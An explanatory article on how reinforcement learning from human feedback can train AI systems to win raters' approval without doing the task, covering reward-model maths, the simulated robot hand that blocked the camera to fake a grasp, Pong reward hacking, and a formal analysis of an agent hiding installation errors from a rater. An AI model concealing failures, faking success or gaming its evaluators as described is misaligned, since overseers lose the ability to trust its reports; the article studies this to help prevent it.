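# Human feedback as a specification: how AI systems trained for approval exploit the people who judge them

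## Human approval as a stand-in for the goal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its work. People compare pairs of outputs, a second network learns to predict which one they will pick, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that this network scores highly. Companies have used versions of this method on most well-known chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The judgements take the place of a written specification of a good answer, and the system learns to produce whatever the judges reward. But the judges see only part of what the system did, usually for a short time, and have their own preferences, so a system can win their approval without doing the task. Feedback gaming is behaviour that raises approval without a matching improvement in the work.

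Developers train AI systems on human judgements because it is often hard to write a formula for what they want. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which gives each action or outcome a number, and the system learns by trial and error to get the highest total it can. In an Atari game, the game's own score can serve as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks with no such ready-made measure. The reward would have to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't help either if the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human's. But a person can still look at two attempts and say which is better. With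 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Similarly, many people who couldn't write a good poem can pick the better of two.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Engineers call the system in training a *policy*, a rule that turns a situation into an action or a prompt into an answer. A chatbot's policy starts as a language model that has learned from a large body of text and then, usually, from examples of good answers.

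RLHF begins with comparisons in which the policy produces two outputs and a person picks one. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were clips one to two seconds long. The contractors had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds on average to choose. With text, there is more to read and the instructions can run to pages, but each comparison still records only which output the person picked.

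To turn such records into numbers, designers assume a rule for how people choose. The usual rule, which statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(β(G(a) − G(b)))

Here a and b are the two outputs, P is the probability that the person picks a, and G(a) and G(b) are the total values of the outputs as that person judges them. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number β sets how closely choices follow the difference in value. If a is better by 2 units, the person picks a about 88% of the time when β is 1 and about 55% of the time when β is 0.1.

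Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value, so enough comparisons determine G for every output, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) points out that this result assumes the person sees everything that happened. If they don't, they choose by the value they *expect* given what they saw, and more data only gives a more precise estimate of that expectation.

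The *reward model* is a network that reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns one number, r(x, y). Training adjusts it to score the answers people picked above the ones they rejected, by minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(x, picked) − r(x, rejected)), with β folded into the scale of r. Designers need this network because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect. Christiano and colleagues collected feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did and used the network to estimate the rest. They also built in an assumption that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but an error that most raters make in the same direction remains, and the fitting procedure cannot distinguish it from a preference.

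The last step trains the policy against the reward model. The objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π, π₀)

Here π is the policy being trained, π₀ is the starting policy, and π(y | x) is the probability that π gives answer y to prompt x. The average is taken over prompts and the answers π gives to them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the same answers, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. Designers set the positive number λ by hand to control how heavily drift is penalized.

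Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the exact solution, which for a chatbot reads:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

The best policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(reward/λ). Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. To prove this, we combine both terms of the objective under one logarithm. For each prompt, the objective becomes −λ times the divergence between π and the right-hand side above, plus λ log Z(x), which does not depend on π. A divergence is never negative, so the best π is the one that makes it zero. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows that training pushes the policy toward answers with higher reward.

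Suppose the starting policy gives a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong but appealing one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the appealing answer one point higher. With the penalty weight λ at 1, the appealing answer's share rises to 23%. It reaches 86% at λ = 0.25 and passes 99.9% at λ = 0.1. The penalty limits the shift, but with only two answers no setting of λ reverses it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, in general, a trait becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with exp(r/λ) among the starting policy's answers, where r is the reward score. The exponential gives extreme scores so much weight that a few rare answers with very high scores can be enough to make a trait more common.

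The penalty is there partly to preserve variety. Korbak and colleagues show that without it the optimum is a policy that produces only the top-scoring text, even if the reward model is perfect. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. (Their own method fits the policy directly to the comparisons, with no separate reward model, but it has the same optimum, so skipping that step doesn't remove the problem.) The penalty protects quality less than this suggests. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same distance from the starting policy, training with an explicit penalty achieves a higher reward-model score than training without one, but no more true reward.

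### True reward, approval and score

The word "reward" tends to refer to three different things. *True reward* is how well an output serves the real goal, such as answering correctly. *Human approval* is how good overseers judge the output to be under the conditions in which they actually judge it. An overseer is anyone whose judgement steers training. The *reward model's score* is a prediction of that approval. Training directly raises the score. This also raises approval if the score predicts it well, and raises true reward if the overseers judge well too.

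Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the idea to RLHF without using the name. They argue that a reward model learns what people approve of, which is not always what benefits them, and that strong optimisation against an imperfect proxy tends to hurt the underlying goal. In a random batch of answers, the ones people like may well be the better ones. But training favours whatever scores highest, including answers people like more than their quality warrants. Approval also becomes weaker evidence of quality, since a high rating could come from good work or from skill at getting high ratings.

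It matters whether an error is in the reward model or in the rater's judgment. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to keep peeled garlic fresh. Because replies with numbered steps have won many comparisons, the reward model gives a high score to one that repeats the same step nine times. Any rater who reads that reply will mark it down, and the new comparisons will correct the reward model. Another reply, tidy and confident, says to cover the cloves in olive oil and leave the jar on the counter for a month. Botulism bacteria can grow in such a jar. A rater who doesn't know this approves the reply, so the reward model makes no error when it predicts approval.

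| Reply | True reward | Human approval | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the cloves | high | high | high |
| One step, nine times over | low | low | high |
| Jar of oil on the counter | low | high | high |

More comparisons from the same people would only reinforce the result in the last row. Catching the mistake requires knowledge from outside the feedback process, such as a food-safety manual. Ordinary evaluation often doesn't include such knowledge. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually test a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people whether they like the results, so the test has the same blind spots as the training.

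### Who does the judging

The classic source of human feedback is hired raters, who follow written instructions and are often paid per item. Users of a product also give feedback, by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two answers. They know better than any contractor what they wanted, but they are also part of the conversation they are judging, and may be rating praise of their own business plan. That makes user feedback an obvious route to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy or of that person's interests.

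An AI judge is a language model that compares or scores outputs in place of a person, often using principles that people wrote. Automatic checks, such as running a program's unit tests or verifying a proof with a proof checker, don't depend on anyone's taste. They can still be wrong, but Shapira and colleagues observe that a faulty check is a badly written specification, whereas a bias in preference data may accurately record what raters liked.

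The 2023 survey by Casper and colleagues was written when RLHF was the main method for turning a language model into a product, but its list of rater failings is still useful. Raters get tired, and those paid per item have a reason to rush. Some have a chatbot do the work. Raters also disagree, and three well-known projects reported agreement rates, among raters or between raters and researchers, of 63% to 77%. Raters may see too little to judge correctly, as when a simulated robot hand only appeared to grasp its object. Even with full information, they can miss faults. In one study of machine-written summaries, people with unlimited time overlooked more than half of the critical errors.

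Comparisons can mislead even when raters answer honestly. In an example from the survey, raters value option A at 1 every time. They value option B at 10 in 40% of cases and, because they overlook its merits, at 0 in the other 60%. A wins most of the comparisons, although B's average value is 4.

Casper and colleagues sort these failings into those that better practice could fix (carelessness and restricted views) and those that no form of RLHF could fully fix (tasks too hard for people to judge and people's capacity to be misled). As they acknowledge, the line between the two groups is soft. Showing raters more helps only if they have time to read it, and they note that limits on time and attention can amount to a restricted view.

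Since then, developers have found alternatives to human ratings. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that one human preference judgement costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from an AI judge costs less than a cent. Where answers can be checked, as in mathematics or code, developers can train on the result of the check. For open-ended prompts, they increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria that an AI grader applies to each answer. One rubric, for a prompt about a museum exhibition, requires exactly five artefacts from different cultures and, more loosely, clear organisation. Developers still use human ratings where no right answer exists, for tasks at the limit of what models can do, and to establish the ground truth for evaluations.

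Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but a lot of bias. The warning about AI feedback is a good one, but the claim about human data holds only when raters err in different directions, and in the garlic jar example they err in the same direction.

Outsiders can't tell how much any one company's training relies on human feedback. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes training as having moved well beyond human feedback alone, with models generating much synthetic data from written specifications, but still gives human feedback a central role. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, but adds that they disclose little about the process. Both papers outline common practice without auditing it. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert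 complains that because industrial RLHF is closed, nobody outside can check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its raters received.

### Selected by approval, or seeking it

The formula for the optimal policy raises the probability of high-scoring answers but does not include a motive. A policy could therefore have many habits that win approval without representing approval internally.

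*Approval-seeking* is a stronger description. It means behaviour directed at winning approval, so it changes when the judge's wishes change. A chatbot might open every reply with a compliment because raters preferred such replies in training. If a user writes that she can't stand compliments, a fixed habit would continue, while approval-seeking behaviour would drop them and try something else. This change wouldn't settle whether the system represents approval as a goal, because training can also select a simple habit of doing what the user asks.

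Evidence on that question is much thinner than evidence of gaming. Casper and colleagues cite a hypothetical scenario in which a system trained with RLHF comes to pursue the mechanism that hands out the reward instead of the intended task. Lang and colleagues leave intention to a separate line of research and define the failures they study by the gap between how good a system's conduct looks to the rater and how good it is. Whether a system has a selected habit or a goal affects what to expect outside training. A habit may misfire in a new setting, but it is still something raters once rewarded. A system that pursued approval as a goal could look for ways of getting it that no rater had encountered.

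## The simulated robot that put its hand between camera and ball

The best-known case of feedback gaming requires no such goal. It comes from OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (13 June 2017), which presented the backflip experiment to a wider public. The "Challenges" section describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp an object while people judged its attempts on video. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

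The trick works because a camera records the direction of each point in a scene but not its distance. In the simplest model of a camera, a point X units to the right, Y units up and Z units ahead lands in the picture at:

(X/Z, Y/Z)

This leaves out a constant for the lens. Doubling all three numbers doesn't change the result, so a hand one metre away and a ball two metres away can appear at the same spot in the image, with the hand covering the ball. People usually judge distance by shadows, by familiar sizes or by comparing two viewpoints. A bare simulated scene with one camera offers few of these clues, and a clip of a second or two leaves little time to look for them.

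### How training could arrive at the trick

OpenAI doesn't describe the training run, but it is fairly easy to reconstruct from the method in the accompanying paper by Christiano and colleagues.

At the start of training, the hand moves more or less at random. To grasp the ball, it has to be in the right place in all three dimensions and close its fingers at the right moment. To appear to grasp it from one camera, the hand only has to be right in two dimensions, because it can be anywhere along the line of sight to the ball. Suppose, for illustration, that a random movement has a 1 in 10 chance of being right in each dimension. Then, ignoring the fingers, 1 attempt in 100 looks well placed and 1 in 1,000 actually is well placed. The early clips would contain many more apparent grasps than real ones.

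A rater now compares a clip in which the hand covers the ball with one in which it waves elsewhere, and picks the first. The rater is following the 2017 paper's instructions to contractors, "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", and in the first clip the hand appears to be grasping the ball.

The reward model learns to give high scores when the hand is between the camera and the ball. It also gives high scores to similar positions that nobody has rated, so the policy gets more reward whenever the hand moves towards the line of sight, and the hand moves there more often. The next clips come from this changed policy, raters pick the most convincing ones, and the process repeats.

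Training might still produce a real grasp by chance. But if it looks the same on screen as the fake, raters can't tell them apart, so the reward model learns to score them equally and training does not favor the real grasp, which is harder.

The way the method chooses clips could make this error harder to catch. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons and mostly sent raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. If the grasping experiment used the same rule, once all three models scored hovering highly, raters would have seen fewer of the clips that might have shown the robot wasn't grasping the ball.

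The policy didn't need to represent a camera, a rater or a false belief for any of this to happen. It could have learned only that certain hand positions earn high reward. Moving the camera after training could have helped test this. If the policy had learned only fixed positions, the hand would have stayed where it was, now visibly beside the ball, whereas a policy with access to the camera's position might have moved the hand to block the new view. OpenAI reports no such test.

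### A thin record and its retellings

OpenAI doesn't say how many raters there were or whether they were contractors or the researchers themselves. It also doesn't report how many comparisons they made, how often the trick appeared, in how many training runs, or how anyone noticed it. It gives no success rate for real grasps before or after the repair. The animation that illustrates the trick already includes the white lines, so readers can't tell whether the hand was still hovering after the repair or whether the researchers added the lines to an older recording.

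The paper doesn't mention the case in its main text or appendices. Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight standard simulated robots and seven Atari games, then used it to teach three new behaviours: the backflip, running on one leg, and keeping level with other cars in a racing game. None of these tasks involves grasping. In the closest one, Reacher, a dot on a robot arm should get as close as possible to a red dot. But the arm moves only in a flat plane, so dots that look close usually are close. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), the companion post from DeepMind, OpenAI's partner in the research, doesn't mention the grasping robot either.

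The method sounds efficient because of figures from the backflip task, in which the researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in under an hour while the simulated robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience. They also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. Nobody has published comparable figures for the grasp.

The evidence is an anecdote, but a credible one, because the researchers were reporting a failure of their own method. It shows that the trick can happen, but not how common it is.

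Later accounts often make the robot sound more calculating. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind essay about systems that meet the letter of an objective but not its purpose, that the agent "learned to fool the human evaluator". They credit the 2017 paper, but the case doesn't appear there. In *Specification Gaming Examples*, the essay's accompanying list of cases, the hand "pretends to grasp an object" and does so "to trick the human evaluator". That entry also names the paper but links to OpenAI's post.

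OpenAI itself had written of policies that "trick the evaluators", so the retellers didn't invent this language. But something can trick people without intending to, as an optical illusion does. "Pretends" implies intent, and nothing on record supports that.

The abstract of *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, mentions algorithms "bypassing human oversight on physical manipulation tasks". That wording wouldn't fit the grasping robot very well, because people watched the clips as planned and approved of them.

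### Pong, where the judgements were right

The paper does report another kind of exploit. To find out which parts of their method mattered, Christiano and colleagues removed them one at a time. In one variant, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. In Pong, where each player tries to knock a ball past the other's paddle, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies, repeating the same sequence of shots.

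Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward model that has only seen early behaviour captures only part of the true reward. An agent new to Pong often misses the ball. Clips of its play can teach the reward model that missing is bad, but they may contain too few winning shots to teach it that scoring is good. In their post, Leike and colleagues call the result reward hacking. When feedback stops early, the reward model has to estimate the value of situations nobody has rated, and the policy moves towards those it overestimates.

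In this experiment, the researchers replaced human raters with a program that always chose the clip with the higher reward in the game, so no person was fooled. In the Atari runs with early feedback only, the program supplied 5,000 comparisons. All of them were correct, but they didn't cover what the agent did later.

More feedback fixes this, because a person who compares a clip of an aimless rally with one in which the agent wins a point will choose the second. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout training, and Leike and colleagues wrote that this lets a human "spot and correct any undesired behaviours".

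That is much too optimistic for the grasping robot. A rater who can't see the gap between hand and ball can't correct it, so new comparisons, the remedy that works for Pong, would only have reinforced the hovering.

The next round of Atari experiments produced exploits closer to the fake grasp. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined comparisons with recordings of expert play. *Specification Gaming Examples* quotes its descriptions of the failures. In Hero, the agent collected reward for shots that narrowly missed a spider. In Private Eye, it collected reward for moves that seemed to lead to a suspect's capture but didn't.

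These near misses look like success, as the hovering hand does, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute them to faults in the reward model. A person who watched a moment longer could see that the spider was still alive, whereas watching the hand for longer from the same angle might not have helped.

### What the white lines repaired

The lines gave raters information they had lacked. OpenAI doesn't explain how the lines worked, but marks at known places in a scene generally help a viewer locate an object by which marks it covers and how large it looks beside them. Once raters can see that the hand is too close to the camera, they'll prefer a real grasp, and the rest of the method can stay the same.

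This was a better response than hiring more raters or asking them to concentrate, since neither would have added depth information to the video. It may also have given the training system no new information. In the paper's robotics tasks, the reward model received the simulator's measurements of the robot, while people watched the video. If the grasping experiment was set up the same way, the reward model could already have had exact positions that the people training it couldn't see.

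The lines couldn't change the comparisons raters had already made, though. In the paper's method, the reward model keeps learning from a database of comparisons, so those made before the repair would continue to favour hovering until new ones outweighed them or someone removed them. (In the Atari experiments, the reward model used only the latest 3,000 comparisons.) OpenAI doesn't say whether the researchers started again with an empty database.

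A bigger limitation is that someone had to notice the trick first. Raters in the 2017 experiments had a "can't tell" button, and the method discarded any pair they used it on. The instructions for the pendulum-balancing task included a warning to expect many such cases, because the pendulum would often be off the side of the screen. Raters can easily see when the pendulum is missing, but the hovering hand looks like a successful grasp, so they have no reason to press the button.

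Christiano and colleagues had anticipated a similar problem elsewhere. The standard versions of the robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, but the researchers removed the penalty because people can't see torques in a video. They could do that in advance because they already knew which quantity was hidden. With the grasp, they seem not to have realised that depth mattered until the policy was exploiting the lack of depth information.

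This trick is easy to check for in a simulator. The program stores the positions of the hand and the ball, so a researcher who is suspicious can calculate the distance between them. People judging a robot in a real kitchen or a long written answer can't check so easily.

The repair also covered only one trick, and OpenAI claims only to have dealt with "this particular problem". Lines that reveal depth would expose a hand that is too close to the camera, but they might not expose one that rests against the ball without gripping it, since the fingers could hide the point of contact. A second camera would catch more of these cases, and asking the robot to carry the ball somewhere would catch others. But each of these measures addresses a failure that the designers have already thought of.

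Many roboticists now use automatic evaluators, built on large pretrained models of images and language, to judge robots' attempts at tasks. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 of these evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed with up to three cameras. One set of tests showed the same attempt with and without the camera view needed to judge it. The best evaluators ranked whole attempts well enough to separate good from bad, but none of the 27 indicated that the necessary view was missing.

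Extra cameras alone won't solve this problem, since a camera can be badly placed or blocked. A useful evaluator would have to detect when its view is inadequate and withhold its score, much as a rater might press "can't tell". Liang and colleagues mention one existing system, ProgressLM, that can return an "unanswerable" response. Such a response would at least give the designers a reason to look for what the camera is missing before a policy learns to exploit it.

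## An installer that hides its error messages

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI agent has to install the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, the toolkit that lets other software run calculations on the card. The rater sees only a log of what the commands print. If the CUDA installation fails, the log normally contains an error. But on Linux, the agent can discard a command's error messages by adding `2>/dev/null` to it. The log then shows only that the drivers were installed, exactly as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

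The rater has to guess whether the agent stopped after installing the drivers or went on, failed, and hid the error. If she mostly assumes that it stopped, she'll prefer the short log to one that shows an error, and training will reward hiding the failure.

In the opposite case, the agent has to install the programming language Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installer prints only errors by default, so a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log. The agent can add a `--verbose` flag, which fills the log with detail that the rater would rather not read. But if she tends to assume that the agent skipped NumPy when the log doesn't mention it, she will choose the longer log when she compares the two, and the agent will learn to clutter the log to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare the agent to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly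 meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

An engineer could fix the first example by recording each command's exit status, a number that normally shows whether the command failed even when its messages are missing. But Lang and colleagues intend the example as a simplified version of systems whose logs run to thousands of lines. They study the general problem of partial observability, in which an overseer sees only part of what a system did or caused. For example, when ChatGPT searches the web, users can rate its answer without seeing the pages behind it.

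### What training learns from the log

In the model, a *state* is everything that is true of the machine at one step, and a run is a sequence of states. Each state has a reward, and the return G(s) is the total reward over the run s. The agent sees the states, but the rater sees only O(s), the log that the run produces. From the log she forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each run that might have produced it. The return as it looks to her is:

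G_obs(s) = sum over all runs s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

This average, weighted by her belief, takes the place of G in the Bradley–Terry rule.

Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers only G_obs, up to a constant, and takes it for G. The policy that comes out maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the runs it produces, when it should maximise J, the average of G. (The derivation requires observations to be deterministic: two states may look the same, but a given state must always look the same way.)

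An example simpler than the paper's own shows the effect. Suppose a successful installation is worth +1 and a failed one −1, and a silent log could mean either. The rater believes with probability 0.6 that silence means success, so they value a hidden failure at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2. Suppose also that the agent can prove a success with a long log, but reading it wastes the rater's time, which subtracts 0.3 from the value.

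| What happened | True return | Return as it looks to the rater | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent success | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 too low |
| Success with a long log | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
| Failure with an error message | −1 | −1 | none |
| Hidden failure | −1 | 0.2 | 1.2 too high |

Hiding the message makes a failure look better by 1.2. The long log makes a success look better by 0.5 but makes the actual outcome worse by 0.3.

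The gap between J_obs and J would disappear if the rater knew the policy and the environment exactly and updated her beliefs perfectly. She would then know how often a silent log hides a failure, and her errors would cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues prove this but call the assumptions unrealistic. The policy changes throughout training, so a rater's idea of what a silent log means can easily become outdated.

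### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Two quantities measure how wrong the rater is about a run:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

In the illustration, the hidden failure has an overestimation error of 1.2, and the silent success has an underestimation error of 0.8. Averaging each type of error over a policy's runs gives a figure for the whole policy.

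Lang and colleagues then compare a policy with a reference policy, usually a truly optimal one. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its J are both lower.

Their Theorem 4.5 shows that these are the only ways to fail when observations are deterministic. If one policy is optimal for J_obs but not for J, and another is optimal for J but not for J_obs, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

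The proof starts from the fact that E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G for any run, because one of the two errors is always zero. Averaged over runs, a policy's overestimation error minus its underestimation error therefore equals J_obs − J. Moving from the truly optimal policy to the one that RLHF selects raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference grows. It can grow only if the overestimation error rises or the underestimation error falls. A rise in overestimation error together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a fall in underestimation error together with the lower J is overjustification.

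The result follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't establish how often the two kinds of optimal policy differ in practice, or how much true reward is lost when they do. The definition of overjustification is also wider than its name suggests. In one version of the NumPy example, the rater is trusting, so the agent installs Python, skips NumPy and lets her assume that NumPy was installed too. Under Lang and colleagues' definitions, this counts as both failures. It is overjustification only because the agent gives up silent successes that the rater undervalued, even though it hasn't justified anything.

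Under the theorem, a policy can also look better than it is and still be the right choice, as happens in one of the paper's examples. In another, the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so training selects a third action that is better than it looks but still not the best.

### How suspicious the rater must be

In the paper's CUDA example, installing the drivers is worth 1 and installing CUDA another 10. A visible failure costs 5. A hidden one costs 5 + r, where r is whatever extra harm the rater sees in concealment. Let p_H be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when the log ends after the drivers. That log looks worth 1 − p_H(5 + r) to her, while a log with an error is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever:

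p_H < 5/(5 + r)

When r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so hiding the error messages is the better strategy unless the rater is more than 83% sure of a cover-up. When r is 5, she would have to be more than 50% sure. If she sees no extra harm in concealment, hiding is the better strategy whenever she has any doubt.

Telling raters to be more suspicious works only when CUDA has a better than one in three chance of installing. Trying is then worthwhile, and a rater whose suspicion is above the threshold gets an agent that tries openly. When the chance is lower, the agent should install the drivers and stop. But stopping always produces the suspicious short log, whereas a hidden attempt produces it only on failure and otherwise produces a visible success. The hidden attempt therefore looks better than stopping, however suspicious the rater is, as long as success is possible at all. Raising her suspicion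 above the threshold only makes the agent openly attempt an installation that will probably fail, so that she doesn't suspect it of hiding a failed one.

The NumPy example has a threshold too. Let p be the chance that NumPy installs, r the cost of the long log, and p_D the probability the rater gives to a silent success when the log ends after Python. If p is high enough for the installation to be worthwhile, the threshold is:

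q = (p(6 − r) − 1)/5

With p at 0.5 and r at 1, q is 0.3. RLHF selects the agent that stops after installing Python if p_D is above q, and the one that prints the long log if p_D is below q. In neither case does it select the best policy, which is to install NumPy quietly. Stopping always looks better than that policy, because a successful quiet install leaves the same log as stopping and a failed one leaves an error.

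Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds in simulation. The simulated behaviour matched the CUDA threshold in every setting and the NumPy threshold in all but four. The reward model was a list with one number for each state, and a program supplied the rater's exact choice probabilities, so the experiments confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about real raters or language models.

### If the training procedure knows what the rater believes

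Some of the damage comes from a mistake designers could in principle correct. Standard RLHF attributes the rater's approval to what the agent did. If the designers knew B, they could have the training procedure attribute her approval to what she *thought* the agent did. If she likes a short log because she thinks the agent stopped after the drivers, the procedure would then learn that stopping is good and would learn nothing about hidden failures.

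Theorem 5.2 gives the limit of this approach. Even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B, the choices are compatible with every return function of the form:

G + G′ + c

Here c is a constant, which doesn't matter. G′ is any function that results from giving some reward to each state and whose average under the rater's belief is zero for every log she could see. Lang and colleagues call the set of such functions the *ambiguity*. Adding one of them to the rater's values wouldn't change any of her choices, so more data can't rule it out.

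In the CUDA example, the ambiguity is dangerous. A successful installation prints the same confirmation whether or not the agent switched off the error messages. Both kinds of success are worth 10, but the rater's comparisons reveal only the average of their values, weighted by how likely she thinks each kind is. If she thinks the two equally likely, values of 30 for success with the messages off and −10 with them on would fit her choices as well as the true values do, and an agent that learned the false values would switch the messages off.

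There is no ambiguity in the NumPy example, even though the rater can't tell a silent success from stopping after Python. The procedure can calculate the value of stopping from the rest of her feedback. It takes the value of installing Python and then visibly failing at NumPy, subtracts the value of visibly failing at the very start, and adds the value of doing nothing. Her average for the short log then gives the value of the silent success.

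Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in four settings, with r at 1.

| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a short log | Standard RLHF | Training that knows B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 0.5 | 0.5 that it hides a failure | hides errors | hides errors |
| CUDA | 0.1 | 0.9 that it hides a failure | tries in full view | stops after the drivers |
| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.9 that NumPy installed quietly | stops after Python | installs quietly |
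| NumPy | 0.5 | 0.1 that NumPy installed quietly | prints the long log | installs quietly |

Standard RLHF fails in all four rows. Training with B known finds the best policy in the last three but fails in the first because of the ambiguity. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. Knowing B exactly therefore guaranteed a good result in only one of the two examples.

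### Whether anyone could know the belief

Nobody has an exact record of what a rater believes, but Theorem 5.4 limits the effect of small errors in the assumed belief. If there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief is off by at most a small amount ρ, the error in the inferred return function is at most ρ times the size of G times a factor that depends only on B. That factor can be very large if B is close to having an ambiguity, and the theorem doesn't cover cases like CUDA, where there already is one.

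Getting even approximately the right B would be hard. Beliefs differ between raters, and the number of possible runs grows very quickly with their length. Designers also can't simply infer a rater's beliefs from her choices. A rater who marks down short logs may think they conceal failures, or she may just dislike short logs. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Mindermann and Armstrong that, without further assumptions, one can't learn both a person's values and how they make choices.

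The model also assumes that the rater averages over possible runs and chooses by the Bradley–Terry rule, which real people don't do. But a more accurate model of human choice wouldn't remove the problem. In another of the paper's examples, the agent has three actions. The best one usually leads to an outcome that the rater can't distinguish from the second action's, but sometimes leads to the third action's outcome. Training gives the two indistinguishable outcomes the same score. If that score is higher than the third outcome's, the agent picks the second action, which always gets it. If it is lower, the agent picks the third. So no rule for how the rater chooses between observations would lead training to the best action.

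The model is probably too optimistic in assuming that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the environment. This leaves out agents that write their own reports, such as a chatbot that tells a user it has made a booking when it hasn't.

The surest remedy is to show raters everything, and Lang and colleagues hope their work will encourage researchers to do so. Where that is too expensive, they suggest combining a few evaluations based on a full view with many cheaper ones based on a partial view.

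### Beliefs about features

A rater who reads an installation log thinks something like "the drivers are in, and CUDA probably isn't", rather than imagining every possible state of the machine. Lang and Forré (2025) rebuilt the theory around such *features* in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In each run, every feature has a true strength and a strength the rater believes it has. The run's value is the sum of the true strengths, each multiplied by how much she likes that feature. Her feedback is the same sum calculated with the believed strengths.

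If designers know how strongly each feature appears in a set of stories and how a child rates them, they can work out the child's likes and dislikes by solving equations. In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories, and the relevant features are rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. The first story contains rule-breaking and a moral lesson, each at strength 1, and she rates it −3. Together with her other three ratings, this shows that she values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear storytelling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. A designer who can recognise these features in a new story can then predict whether she'll like it.

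In a second example, the rater judges blocks of computer code, one of which contains a security vulnerability she doesn't notice. She never thinks she is seeing a vulnerability, so her ratings contain no information about how much she minds them, and a return function that *rewards* vulnerabilities fits her feedback perfectly. Adding another block with a vulnerability she does spot solves the problem, even though she still misjudges the earlier one.

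This is encouraging because raters don't have to be right every time. But the procedure requires knowing that the rater overlooked the vulnerability in the earlier block. Using the result on new code also requires measuring how vulnerable that code really is, which she couldn't do.

Lang and Forré accept that nobody has a full list of a rater's features, let alone her beliefs about them. They prove that a substitute for the true model is enough if it has no ambiguity of its own and *covers* the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true model can. Coverage is guaranteed if some linear function translates the substitute's features into the rater's, both for what happened and for what she believes happened.

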